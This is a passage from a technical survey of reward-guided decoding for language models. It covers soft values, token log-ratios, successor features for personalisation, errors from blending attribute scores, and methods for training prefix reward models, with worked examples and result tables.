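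Zhou and colleagues found a large difference in divergence when they steered eight-billion-parameter Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Problems and base model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, average reward | Accuracy, soft value | KL, average reward | KL, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
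| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Accuracy is only 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than with average rewards, and the kind of score may not explain the whole gain. Zhou and colleagues also changed the training loss and collected fresh data from the steered model. In ablations on validation problems, the new loss added 0.9 and 2.0 points, and a second round of data added 1.2 and 1.1 points.

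An example helps explain the divergence. Suppose β = 0.1, their usual setting, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and two candidate tokens lead to a correct answer with probabilities 1 and 0.5. Using average rewards multiplies the odds of the better token by exp(0.5/0.1), or 148, while using soft values multiplies them by 2. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the factors are 1.09 for average rewards and 9.6 for soft values. A decoder that uses averages therefore favours the better token too strongly when both tokens are promising and too weakly when success is rare. User rewards are seldom only 0 or 1, but the second error matters for any user who prefers a kind of answer that the base model rarely writes.

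### What a single log-ratio contains

Rearranging the exact rule gives the log-ratio of one token:

β log [tilted(token | prefix)/base(token | prefix)] = V(prefix + token) − V(prefix).

A token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, is the change in soft value that the token causes. When these changes are summed over a whole response, the soft value of each intermediate prefix is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The sum is therefore the reward of the complete response minus the soft value of the prompt, β log Z(x), which is constant for a given prompt. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive this in *From r to Q* for language models trained on comparisons. They also allow for rewards on individual tokens, in which case each log-ratio includes the token's own reward as well as the change in value.

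In the example, the soft value of the bare prompt is 1.51, and the log-ratios are as follows.

| Response | Log-ratio of the first token | Log-ratio of the ending | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.34 | 2.15 | 2.49 | 4 |
| A, poor ending | 0.34 | −1.85 | −1.51 | 0 |
| B | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 | 1 |

The token log-ratios in each response sum to its reward minus 1.51. Token A has the same positive log-ratio in a response with a reward of 4 as in one with a reward of 0, because the rest of the response has not been chosen when A is generated.

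Suppose the base model produces the good ending after A only 1% of the time instead of 10%. The user's reward for each response stays the same, but the log-ratio of A falls from 0.34 to −0.33, and that of B rises from −0.51 to 0.25. A token's score therefore depends on what the base model tends to write next and on the strength of steering, as well as on the user's rewards, so it is not a preference about that token.

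The user's choices also cannot reveal a true reward for each token. Rafailov and colleagues show that one can assign any number to each unfinished prefix, then adjust each token's reward by adding the number for the prefix that includes the token and subtracting the number for the prefix before it, without changing the predicted choices between complete responses. Token rewards therefore have an undetermined constant for every unfinished prefix, not just one for each prompt.

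The sign of a log-ratio is also easy to misread, because ordinary text from the base model will contain many tokens with negative scores even if the user has no objection to it. The average log-ratio over the base model's own next tokens is negative wherever steering changes the probabilities, and zero elsewhere. In the example, it is −0.09.

Log-ratios can still show where a response goes wrong. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of summaries, then planted two errors in a summary of a post about a job interview, changing a salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the altered words. This fits the theory, since an error lowers the forecast where it appears and a second error lowers it again. But the evidence consists of a few colour-coded examples, with no count of how often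 the method finds the right words.

The sum of log-ratios from the start of a response to some point gives the soft value, or forecast, at that point, up to a constant. The sum over one step gives the change in forecast during that step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) compares the two sums as ways to judge whether a reasoning step is correct. With the reward model of Yuan and colleagues, the average score on the ProcessBench benchmark was 23.8 with sums over the whole prefix and 25.4 with sums over the step alone. A plausible reason for the gap is that a correct step after a mistake can still belong to a prefix with a poor forecast.

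Yuan and colleagues define the reward of a response as its total log-ratio between two language models. They prove that the sum of the log-ratios over a prefix then equals the prefix's soft value, for any pair of models and any training objective. This is an identity about probabilities and does not show that the reward matches a user's preferences. REAR, by Zhang and colleagues, relies on the same property of totals. It ranks responses by sums in which the state-dependent terms of the individual tokens cancel.

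A decoder can also score tokens by the log-ratio alone, without the base probability. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) compare a model before and after preference training and choose the token with the highest log-ratio. Since V(prefix) is the same for every candidate, this is also the token with the highest soft value. They argue that the trained model's probabilities are a poor guide to reward, because the tilted distribution still gives a worse response a higher probability if its base probability is high enough.

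If tokens were scored by log-ratio alone, a necessary word to which both models give a probability of 0.9 would score zero, below an odd word whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01. Berdoz and colleagues therefore exclude improbable tokens with the same kind of cutoff as CoPe. With a Llama model on the UltraFeedback dataset, their decoder's responses received an average score of 2.21 from a separate reward model, compared with 0.68 for greedy decoding with the trained model and 0.85 for the better of two samples. The decoder beat greedy decoding on 86% of prompts there, but on only 61% in a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

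### Adding user weights

The soft value described so far is specific to one reward. A service with many users would have to estimate it separately for each one, unless it could compute part of the value once and share it across users. In *PAD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose doing this with successor features, an older idea from reinforcement learning.

Assume that each token contributes some amount of each shared reward feature, and that the user's reward is the weighted sum of these contributions. Fix a continuation policy, which is a rule for choosing all later tokens. The successor features ψ of a prefix are then the average amounts of each feature still to come under that policy, and

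average future reward = w₁ψ₁ + … + w_Kψ_K.

Suppose the base model follows a prefix with a plain answer half the time and a technical one the other half. Their features in the earlier table were (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the prefix's successor features are the average, (1, 1). The expected reward is 1.5 for Ana, whose weights are 1 and 0.5, and 1.25 for Ben, whose weights are 0.25 and 1. These values are exact, and the system needs only one pair of numbers per prefix to calculate them for every user.

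The weighted sum is exact for the average under a fixed policy because both users get the same continuations. PAD also writes the value under the best policy for the user as a weighted sum. But a decoder that steers for Ana will mostly continue with the plain answer, and one that steers for Ben with the technical answer, so the features of the rest of the response depend on the weights. For a user with new weights, Chen and colleagues multiply those weights by the successor features of a policy that is optimal for earlier weights. This gives the value of the old policy to the new user, which is generally lower than the value of the best policy for that user. They bound the loss by the distance between the new weights and the nearest earlier ones, multiplied by the size of the features and the number of tokens, so the guarantee gets weaker as responses get longer.

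In practice, PAD's features are log-ratios between a trained copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and the original. Its data consist of about 225,000 examples with scores or labels for attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The user's preference is a short text, such as "expert and comprehensive", which stands before the question. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the weighted total log-ratio as the reward, and has two stages:

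1. Set every weight to 1 and train the model that supplies the features.
2. Freeze that model and train an additional layer to produce weights from the preference text.

During the first stage, the loss depends only on the sum of the features, so it does not push them to separate into humour, helpfulness and so on. The model can also adapt its log-ratios directly to the preference text in its prompt. PAD's results therefore do not show how much the weights contribute.

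PAD decodes greedily by the same rule as Khanov and colleagues, with ten candidates per step and the weighted log-ratio as the token score. PAD's β multiplies the score, so it corresponds to 1/β here, but the default is 1 in both conventions.

Chen and colleagues compared PAD with nine other methods on three attributes, steering towards one at a time or all three together. The table shows scores from three separate reward models on one of their two test sets, and how often GPT-4 rated each method's output above the base model's.

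| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humour | GPT-4 preference, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.93 | – |
| Prompt, one attribute | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.79 | 78% |
| PAD, one attribute | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 84% |
| Prompt, three attributes | 0.84 | 0.98 | −1.28 | 76% |
| PAD, three attributes | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 78% |

When PAD targeted one attribute at a time, it raised the average reward from 0.32 to 1.28, and humour accounts for about five-sixths of that rise. Humour suits guided decoding because the base model seldom produces jokes. When Chen and colleagues instead used PAD's score to select the best of ten finished responses, humour rose only from −0.92 to −0.78, while harmlessness ended slightly higher than with guided decoding. Selection took 1,250 seconds, compared with 256 for PAD and 120 for the base model alone. PAD doubled memory use, from about 17 to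 34 gigabytes.

On the second test set, GPT-4 preferred PAD's three-attribute output to the base model's 69% of the time. MetaAligner, which corrects finished responses with a second model, reached 72%. In a further test, PAD did better than MetaAligner and prompting on all eight combinations of attributes. That test included "expert", "informative" and "creative", which were absent from PAD's training. As with most of the methods, the users were simulated. Chen and colleagues also point out that their reward models sometimes disagreed with GPT-4.

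PAD then used the same scores to steer four other base models, and GPT-4 preferred the steered output in 75% to 85% of cases. The average reward rose for three of the models but stayed level for a Llama 2 chat model, at 0.96 against 0.97, because the reward for humour fell from 1.38 to 1.08. The log-ratios describe changes in soft value over the continuations of the model PAD learned them from, so they may be wrong for a model that would continue differently.

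### Why soft values do not blend

A decoder that combines soft values by user weights can get the wrong value for a user with mixed weights. The same two continuations, with features (2, 0) and (0, 2), are equally likely, and β = 1. A user with weights (1, 0) has possible rewards of 2 and 0, so the soft value is log[(e² + 1)/2], or 1.43. By symmetry, it is also 1.43 for weights (0, 1). A user with weights (0.5, 0.5) gets a reward of 1 from either continuation, so the soft value is 1. Averaging the first two users' values would give 1.43, which is 0.43 too high.

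The average is calculated as if the decoder could get the best of both attributes, but each continuation offers only one. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) studied this problem for robot control and proved that such an average never underestimates the true value. It is exact only if the difference between the two rewards is the same for every continuation.

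An overestimate that is the same for every token disappears when the decoder normalises the scores. It causes errors when tokens differ in how much their endings force a choice between features. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two next tokens. One is a fork, which is equally likely to lead to the plain or the technical answer. The other always leads to the mixed answer, which has features (1.5, 1.5). For the user with equal weights, the mixed answer is worth 1.5 and the other two are worth 1.

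| β | True soft value of the fork | Blended soft value | Exact probability of the fork | Probability with blended values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.93 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With strong steering, blending the scores almost always selects the fork, so the user gets either a plain or a technical answer instead of the compromise they would prefer. This happens even when the soft values for each attribute are exact.

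The loss falls mainly on users who want a balance, who are presumably common. Users with a single dominant taste lose little, because their weights are close to a case for which the system has the right value. Negative weights cause a different error. For someone with weights (−1, 0), who dislikes plainness, the possible rewards at the fork are −2 and 0, and the soft value is −0.57. Reversing the sign of the plainness score would give −1.43, which is too low because the decoder can still avoid the plain ending later. Drift, which blends attribute log-ratios and allows negative weights, can make both errors.

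Blending is exact for complete responses because their rewards are weighted sums of features. Best-of-N can therefore combine attributes without this problem. A sampler could also avoid it by raising two tilted distributions over whole responses to the power of their weights, multiplying them, and normalising the result once. A decoder that blends token scores normalises at every token, which discards information about how much the two distributions disagree on later tokens.

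Hunt and colleagues derive the missing correction from that disagreement. At the fork, a decoder that steers only for plainness chooses the plain ending with probability 0.88, and one that steers only for precision does so with probability 0.12. For each ending, the square root of the product of the two decoders' probabilities is 0.324. These sum to 0.648, and −log 0.648 is 0.43, which equals the overestimate. If the two decoders had agreed, the sum would have been 1 and the correction zero. In longer text, the correction for a prefix depends on the corrections for all the prefixes that may follow it, so a network has to learn it for each mixture of weights. Hunt and colleagues note that this becomes much harder with more than two rewards.

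They also analyse a cautious alternative, which scores each action by the best result that any stored policy would achieve under the new weights. For the user with equal weights, both stored decoders get a reward of 1 at the fork but incur an unnecessary penalty of 0.33 for favouring one ending, so the estimate is 0.67. The true value of 1 lies between this estimate and the blended estimate of 1.43. In Hunt and colleagues' simulated control tasks, their corrected method matched or beat both alternatives throughout.

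*Merge and Guide* (2025) calls the weighted sum a standard approach to steering language models by several objectives. Its main objection is to the computation needed to run a separate value model for each objective. It proposes merging the models' parameters before decoding, so that only one model has to run, but merging does not make the output equal to the soft value of the combined reward.

How much users lose in practice is unclear. In PAD's results, going from one attribute to three lowered helpfulness from 1.31 to 0.96 and humour from 1.50 to 0.75. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a joke can make an answer less helpful. To measure the rest, one could train a value model on one fixed combination of attributes and compare the responses it guides with those guided by the blended scores.

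In principle, a system can share work between users and still get exact values. A complete continuation has the same features for every user, so the system can reuse continuations across users if it stores each one's features separately. At the fork, it would store (2, 0) and (0, 2) with equal probability, then compute the rewards and the soft value from each user's weights. The successor features (1, 1) are only the average of that distribution, and a token that always leads to an answer with features (1, 1) has the same successor features. For a user who cares only about plainness, though, the soft value is 1.43 at the fork and 1 for the other token.

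## Learning token scores from comparisons of whole responses

The exact token score depends on everything the base model might write after the token. Users compare only complete responses, so a method has to use those comparisons to score prefixes that nobody has judged.

### Applying an ordinary reward model to prefixes

In the simplest approach, Khanov and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of complete responses and applied it unchanged to prefixes. The model picked the preferred response in 74.58% of held-out pairs. With a 2.7-billion-parameter base model and ten candidates per token, generation took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding. Their main comparison was with greedy decoding, which answered one question about Christmas lights by asking three times in a row how many strings of lights there were. Against two common ways of sampling from the base model, the steered responses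 won or tied in only 54% to 55% of GPT-4's judgements, which leaves little or no advantage when ties are excluded.

The training gives no reason to expect meaningful prefix scores, because the Bradley-Terry loss contains only the rewards of complete responses. Changing the score of an unfinished prefix does not change the loss. Rashid and colleagues could therefore prove that a prefix may receive any value. In their example, a reward model gives complete responses their correct rewards and every prefix a score of zero. It fits the comparisons perfectly, but a decoder that uses it follows the base model at every token except the last.

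Even the last token's score can be misleading. Comparisons leave the rewards' additive constant undetermined, so every complete response could have a reward near 5. Whenever the end-of-response token is a candidate, it then scores about 5 and every other token scores 0, so the decoder tends to stop early. If the rewards were near −5, it would avoid stopping. The constant therefore affects the length of responses, even though it doesn't change how complete responses rank.

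The theorem shows what the loss permits, but a real network might still score prefixes sensibly because it uses the same parameters for prefixes and complete texts. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested this on seven reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models identified the preferred response in 84% to 94% of pairs when they scored complete responses, and in 48% to 60% when they scored only the first half of each response. Only the two largest models did clearly better than guessing on the first halves.

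The scores also change sharply from one token to the next. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the mean squared change was 9.18, so a typical change was about 3. If noise alone made the scores of candidates for the same position differ by that much, steering at β = 1 would multiply the odds between them by about 20. A decoder's task is also harder than this test, because it compares candidate prefixes that differ in one token, while the first halves of two responses may differ in every sentence.

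### Training on prefixes with inherited labels

The most direct repair is to include prefixes in the training data. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a pair to the same length i and assume that the prefix of the preferred response is also preferred. Their loss for each length is

−log σ(r(first i tokens of the preferred response) − r(first i tokens of the other response)).

They interpret the label as comparing the complete responses rather than the prefixes. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ(r₁ − r₂) equals the probability that a response beginning with prefix 1 is preferred to one beginning with prefix 2. The score then summarises how well the prefix's continuations did in the training comparisons.

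However, a chance of winning differs from a soft value. In the earlier example, the response starts with A or B with equal probability. A leads to a reward of 4 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, while B always leads to 1. If the data contain the same mix of endings, a response that starts with B beats one that starts with A 66% of the time, so training scores B 0.68 higher than A. At β = 1, the decoder then picks A with probability 0.34, while the exact rule picks it with probability 0.70. Winning by a large margin counts for hardly more than winning by a moderate one, so the rare reward of 4 after A has little influence on the score.

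The proof also requires the chances of winning to fit the Bradley-Terry formula, but chances averaged over different endings usually don't. Suppose a third opening, C, always leads to a reward of 0. The chances of winning imply that B leads A by 0.68 and A leads C by 0.19, so B should lead C by 0.87. The actual lead is 1, so no set of scores can fit all three pairs exactly.

Rashid and colleagues describe the resulting decoder as a ratio of two policies:

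P(token | prefix) ∝ T_i(prefix + token) / T_(i−1)(prefix).

Here T_i is a tilted distribution over texts of exactly i tokens, calculated as if those texts were complete responses. Dividing T_i by T_(i−1) gives the base probability of the last token, multiplied by exp(change in score/β). If both distributions came from a single distribution over complete responses, summing T_i over all possible last tokens would give T_(i−1). That requires the prefix scores to satisfy the soft Bellman equation, up to a constant for each length, but the loss does not enforce this.

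Rashid and colleagues argue that none of these distributions is a better target than the others. But a user's reward is defined on complete responses, so the target should be the full-length distribution, which the ratio generally fails to reproduce. Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch because the exact next-token probabilities are intractable.

In their tests, a separate reward model scored 100 responses per method. The table shows the average scores on Reddit summaries, dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the UltraFeedback dataset.

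| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the base model | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Ordinary reward model on prefixes | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Reward model trained on prefixes | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Prefix training clearly helped on summaries, although part of that gain came from sampling tokens instead of choosing them greedily (greedy choice scored 2.06). On dialogue, the gain of 0.09 is well within the standard errors of about 0.2. Best-of-10 scored far higher on dialogue and UltraFeedback.

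Each token still takes ten passes through the reward model, one per candidate. For the summaries, each pass took a little under half the computation of a base model pass, so the ten passes added 4.3 times the base model's computation. For the dialogues, the reward model was about 20 times smaller than the base model, and the passes added only 0.47 times the base model's computation. Best-of-10 adds nine times, before scoring. Training needs few extra examples, since a sample of prefixes twice the size of the original dataset worked as well as one three times its size.

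### Predicting the reward of sampled endings

Prefix scores can also come from a reward model that judges only complete responses, if a second model learns to predict its verdicts early. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train such a prefix scorer V. In one version, which follows an earlier method called FUDGE, the base model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and V learns to predict that score from every prefix. The loss is

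½ × sum over prefixes of (V(prefix) − reward of the complete response)².

When the same prefix leads to different endings in different samples, the prediction that minimises squared error is their average reward, not the soft value. In the method's theory, the average is optimal only because the objective values each token as if the base model wrote everything after it.

Another version, CD-Q, doesn't need to sample endings. For an unfinished prefix, it replaces the observed reward with

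sum over tokens of base(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token),

and it uses the reward itself only when the response is complete. Since the base model's probabilities are part of the target, the training responses can come from any source. Both versions estimate the same average, and both need only one pass through the scorer per token, which returns scores for the whole vocabulary.

When Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, steering token by token gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than training the model directly, but it brought little improvement with a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness. Applying the same scorers to blocks of text worked much better. The base model generates several continuations of up to 32 tokens, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest prefix score, then repeats the process for the next block. Longer blocks gave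 better results, though none matched best-of-N on helpfulness and harmlessness. With the length reward, choosing among six blocks at a time did about as well as best-of-50.

Human preference is harder to predict than length, which probably explains much of the contrast. When Mudgal and colleagues used the scorers to judge complete responses, both picked the preferred response in about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. A scorer that loses this much accuracy on complete text is unlikely to distinguish prefixes that differ in one token. Rashid and colleagues also found that Controlled Decoding did worse than the ordinary reward model on summaries, scoring 0.32 against 1.57.

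### Writing the reward as a sum of token probabilities

The methods so far start from a network that outputs one number for a text. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use a language model as the reward model instead, and define the reward of a response as the log-probability which that model assigns to it:

r(x, y) = sum over tokens of log π_r(token | prefix).

Here π_r is a trainable distribution over next tokens. Training uses ordinary comparisons of complete responses, with the loss

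−log σ(β_r × [log π_r(preferred response) − log π_r(other response)]),

where β_r is a constant. Every prefix now has a score by construction, because the total reward is a sum of token terms. The decoder multiplies the two models' probabilities,

P(token | prefix) ∝ base(token | prefix) × π_r(token | prefix)^(1/β),

and needs one pass through each model per token.

This resembles reading a reward from a log-ratio, but without subtracting a second model's log-probability. Training therefore doesn't depend on any particular base model, so one reward model can steer several base models. But π_r then contains ordinary language patterns as well as preferences. In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained π_r from a copy of the base model and decoded with β = 1. Before any training on comparisons, the decoder would therefore have squared the base model's probabilities. In the earlier table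 for "The sky is blue because sunlight", this raises "scatters" from 0.60 to 0.78 although no preference is involved. Sampling the base model at a temperature of 0.5 has exactly this effect, so it would be a useful control.

The two constants also combine, because the reward that explains the users' choices is β_r times the log-probability. Steering with β_r = 0.05 and β = 1 is therefore equivalent to using β = 0.05 in the usual formula. With these values, if a user would choose one complete response over another 73% of the time, the tilted distribution multiplies the base model's odds of producing the first rather than the second by e^20, or almost 500 million.

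#### What the expressiveness proof covers

Requiring the reward to be a log-probability might seem to rule out some preferences. Xu and colleagues prove that it does not. Take any reward r and define

π_r(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / sum over all responses z of exp(r(x, z)).

The logarithm of π_r equals r minus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term affects neither Bradley-Terry choices nor the tilted distribution, so log π_r predicts the same choices and defines the same target as r. There is also a proof that only one distribution π_r does this for each set of equivalent rewards.

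The proof guarantees that a suitable π_r exists, but not that training on a limited set of comparisons will find it or that sampling token by token will reach the target. The tilted distribution multiplies two probabilities for the complete response and normalises the result once, while GenARM's decoder normalises after every token.

In the example with A and B, with all constants set to 1 and the rewards known exactly, π_r gives A a probability of 0.95, because exp(4) is much larger than the other terms. The base model gives A and B equal probability, so the decoder also picks A with probability 0.95, compared with 0.70 under the exact rule. The exact rule weights each ending by its base probability, but π_r gives the good ending after A the same weight as the poor one, although the base model writes the good ending only 10% of the time.

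Decoding can be skewed in this way even for a user with no preferences. Suppose nine different endings can follow A and only one can follow B, and the user likes all ten responses equally. The matching π_r gives each response a probability of 0.1, so A gets 0.9. If the base model chooses A half the time, the decoder should leave that unchanged, but it chooses A 90% of the time. A pretrained network won't literally count endings, but the loss does not remove this kind of error. Xu and colleagues note that, under a different model of how people choose, their token scores can be interpreted as changes in expected return when the aim includes keeping the choice of tokens varied. This fits the example, because such an aim favours openings with many possible continuations.

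#### How well it works

GenARM produced good text despite this gap in the theory. On 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses to those from Khanov and colleagues' rule in 65.3% of cases and preferred the older rule's in 26.4%. GenARM roughly tied with a model trained directly on the same kind of comparisons, winning 48.0% of cases and losing 45.1%. It took 7.28 seconds to write 128 tokens. The older rule took 7.74 seconds, and Transfer-Q, which extends each candidate token by 20 more before scoring it, took 130.53. Training GenARM took only 4% longer than training an ordinary reward model of the same size.

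A seven-billion-parameter reward model also steered base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement from training that model directly, measured by win rates against a smaller model. In the same tests, the rule of Khanov and colleagues produced gibberish at its usual weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4. GenARM beat best-of-16 in every direct comparison, but best-of-16 had the higher length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4's answers.

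### Matching only the average score

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) returns to predicting the final reward, but relaxes the requirement on individual prefixes. Its aggregate value-matching loss for a response with T tokens is

(average of V over the T prefixes − reward of the complete response)².

The usual loss, as in Controlled Decoding, compares each prefix's score with the reward separately. It equals the aggregate loss plus the variance of the scores within the response, so the aggregate loss differs only in not penalising that variation. For example, if the reward is 6 and the scores are 2, 6 and 10, their average is 6, so the aggregate loss is zero, while the usual loss is 10.7.

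Scores of 0, 0 and 18 also give an aggregate loss of zero. The problem that Rashid and colleagues found therefore returns in a new form, because every unfinished prefix can score zero if the final score is large enough. The researchers criticise the usual loss for giving all prefixes of a response the same target. Over many responses, however, that loss has a definite solution for each prefix, the average final reward, while the aggregate loss has none. Any success must come from how the network shares what it learns between similar prefixes.

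The experimental results are nevertheless favourable. The researchers steered two small base models at every token and used a Skywork reward model to score 100 responses per test. The training rewards came from another reward model in the same series, so the evaluation is not fully independent.

| Source of token scores | Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B, helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B, harmlessness | Llama-3.2-1B, helpfulness |
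|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.47 | 1.81 | −21.17 | −17.96 |
| Ordinary reward model on prefixes | −3.51 | −9.57 | −17.34 | −18.05 |
| Usual prediction loss | 12.99 | 3.13 | −6.37 | −12.43 |
| Aggregate loss | 16.25 | 5.53 | −3.78 | −8.52 |

Training on prefixes at all produced the largest gain in harmlessness, and the aggregate loss added a smaller gain in every test. Applying an ordinary reward model to prefixes made Qwen's answers much less helpful than they were without steering.

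To see what the scores reflected, the researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" into responses. For Qwen on one dataset, when the phrase appeared halfway through, the aggregate model scored it 4.80 standard deviations below the rest of the response, compared with 1.28 for the model with the usual loss. When the phrase appeared at the very beginning, the usual loss produced the larger drop, 5.23 against 2.09.

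This test compares the nonsense phrase with all the surrounding text, so it favours a model whose score recovers after the phrase. A good forecast of the response's quality should fall and stay low, because the response remains flawed after the phrase ends. The aggregate model may have learned to rate the latest words instead. That can still help a decoder avoid bad words, but it gives less guidance when a good response needs an unremarkable opening.

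The system also saves computation by steering only where the base model is uncertain. At each token it calculates the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, which is low when one token dominates, and uses the value model only if the entropy exceeds a threshold. With ten candidates and a value model as large as the base model, steering every token adds about ten times the base model's computation. Steering 20% of tokens reduces this to about two times, which was usually enough to match best-of-8.

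The best results generally came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering selectively instead of at every token raised Qwen3-1.7B's helpfulness score from 4.16 to 6.20, although its average rating from GPT-4o rose only from 6.89 to 6.97 out of 10. When the base model is nearly certain of the next token, changing its choice usually helps little, and a large error in the value score can cause a necessary word to be replaced.

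### Making prefix scores consistent with the final score

Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, keeps the ordinary reward model and adds two terms to its Bradley-Terry loss:

- Lookahead consistency is the sum over prefixes of (prefix score − final score)².
- Smoothness is the sum over tokens of (score before the token − score after the token)².

In both terms, training treats the later score as a fixed target and changes only the earlier one. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its final scores less accurate.

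These terms correspond to the two versions of Controlled Decoding. Lookahead consistency trains the network to predict the final outcome directly, as in FUDGE, and smoothness trains it to predict the next forecast, as in CD-Q. If training succeeds, each leads to a forecast of the average final reward over responses in the preference data, so the forecast may be wrong for a base model that writes differently. The method needs no separate value model or newly sampled responses. The trained network reads text from left to right, so a single pass over a response gives a score at every token.

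The table shows how often ordinary and consistent reward models identified the preferred response, on held-out pairs from the Skywork preference dataset.

| Reward model | Complete, ordinary | First half, ordinary | Complete, consistent | First half, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 84.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 86.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 89.7% | 78.1% |
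| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |

The first half of a response therefore contains most of the information needed to predict the choice, but ordinary training fails to extract it. Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed, and small models gained much less than large ones. The results also depended on the dataset. On comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the consistent Llama model reached only 66.1% on first halves and 72.5% on complete responses. The log-ratio method of Yuan and colleagues was more accurate on first halves for the two smallest models, but less accurate on complete responses at every size.

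The weights on the two terms must be chosen carefully. With lookahead consistency alone, a weight of 0.01 raised the Llama model's accuracy on first halves from 53.4% to 77.9% without reducing its accuracy on complete responses. A weight of 1 cut accuracy on complete responses from 92.6% to 72.8%.

Nikulkov also checked whether the prefix scores were unbiased forecasts. Early in a response, the scores were too low for responses that users preferred and too high for those they rejected, and both errors shrank as more text became available. Unbiased forecasts can also show this pattern, since a 50% forecast of heads for a fair coin is too low whenever the coin lands heads. Stronger evidence of bias is that the prefix score correlated positively with the amount by which the final score exceeded it. Prefixes with high scores tended to finish higher still, so the scores responded too weakly to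 the text so far. The score also often jumped at the final token, because until then the response could still add a correction or a mistake.

In one example, a model listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The consistent score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first mistake in a mathematical solution, the method scored 44.9 after training on mathematics but only 23.7 after training on general preferences. A method that forecasts well for ordinary conversation may therefore still judge individual steps poorly.

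Nikulkov also applied the method to reinforcement learning, using the same network for both the rewards and the forecasts. This reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar reward scores. These results are encouraging for guided decoding, but decoding demands more of the scores because it repeatedly compares several candidate tokens after the same prefix and acts on the differences between their scores.

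### Conditioning one model on a vector of trade-offs

Most of these methods learn one reward for everybody. To serve different users, Xu and colleagues train a separate GenARM reward model for each attribute and combine them while decoding:

P(token | prefix) ∝ base(token | prefix) × product over attributes of π_k(token | prefix)^(w_k/β).

Here w_k is the user's weight on attribute k. With two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, this gave better trade-offs than merging the parameters of two specially trained language models. It did about as well as retraining with reinforcement learning for each set of weights. The two reward models, with seven billion parameters each, could also steer a 65-billion-parameter base model. But each attribute adds another pass per token, and the product has the blending problem described earlier.

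PARM and UniARM replace the separate models with a single autoregressive reward model that takes the vector of weights as an input, so the decoder needs one extra pass per token however many attributes there are. The model can also learn a score for a combination of weights that differs from the blend of the individual attribute scores.

The earlier fork example shows how much this could help. One token leads with equal probability to a plain answer or a technical one, another always leads to a mixed answer, and the user weights plainness and precision equally. At β = 1, the exact rule chooses the first token with probability 0.38. Combining two perfect GenARM models gives 0.65, while a single perfect model conditioned on the user's weights would give 0.55. Conditioning therefore removes the error from blending the models, but not the error from normalising after every token.

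Training a conditioned model also requires data on what users with mixed weights would choose, which labels for separate attributes don't directly provide. Suppose one response leads by 3 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on harmlessness. A user with weights of 0.5 on each has a reward gap of 1 and would choose it 73% of the time. If training gave the two sets of labels equal importance, the model would instead learn the average of the two choice rates, 95% and 27%, which is 61%. That corresponds to a gap of only 0.45, so when attributes conflict, the steering would be weaker than the user's weights imply.

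A user or a service can specify the weight vector, or a system could fit it to the user's choices, as PReF and LoRe do. Fitted weights apply only to the features they were estimated with, so a weight on a learned feature can't be used directly in a model that takes a weight on helpfulness as input.

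## How errors in token scores build up, and when token-by-token learning is possible

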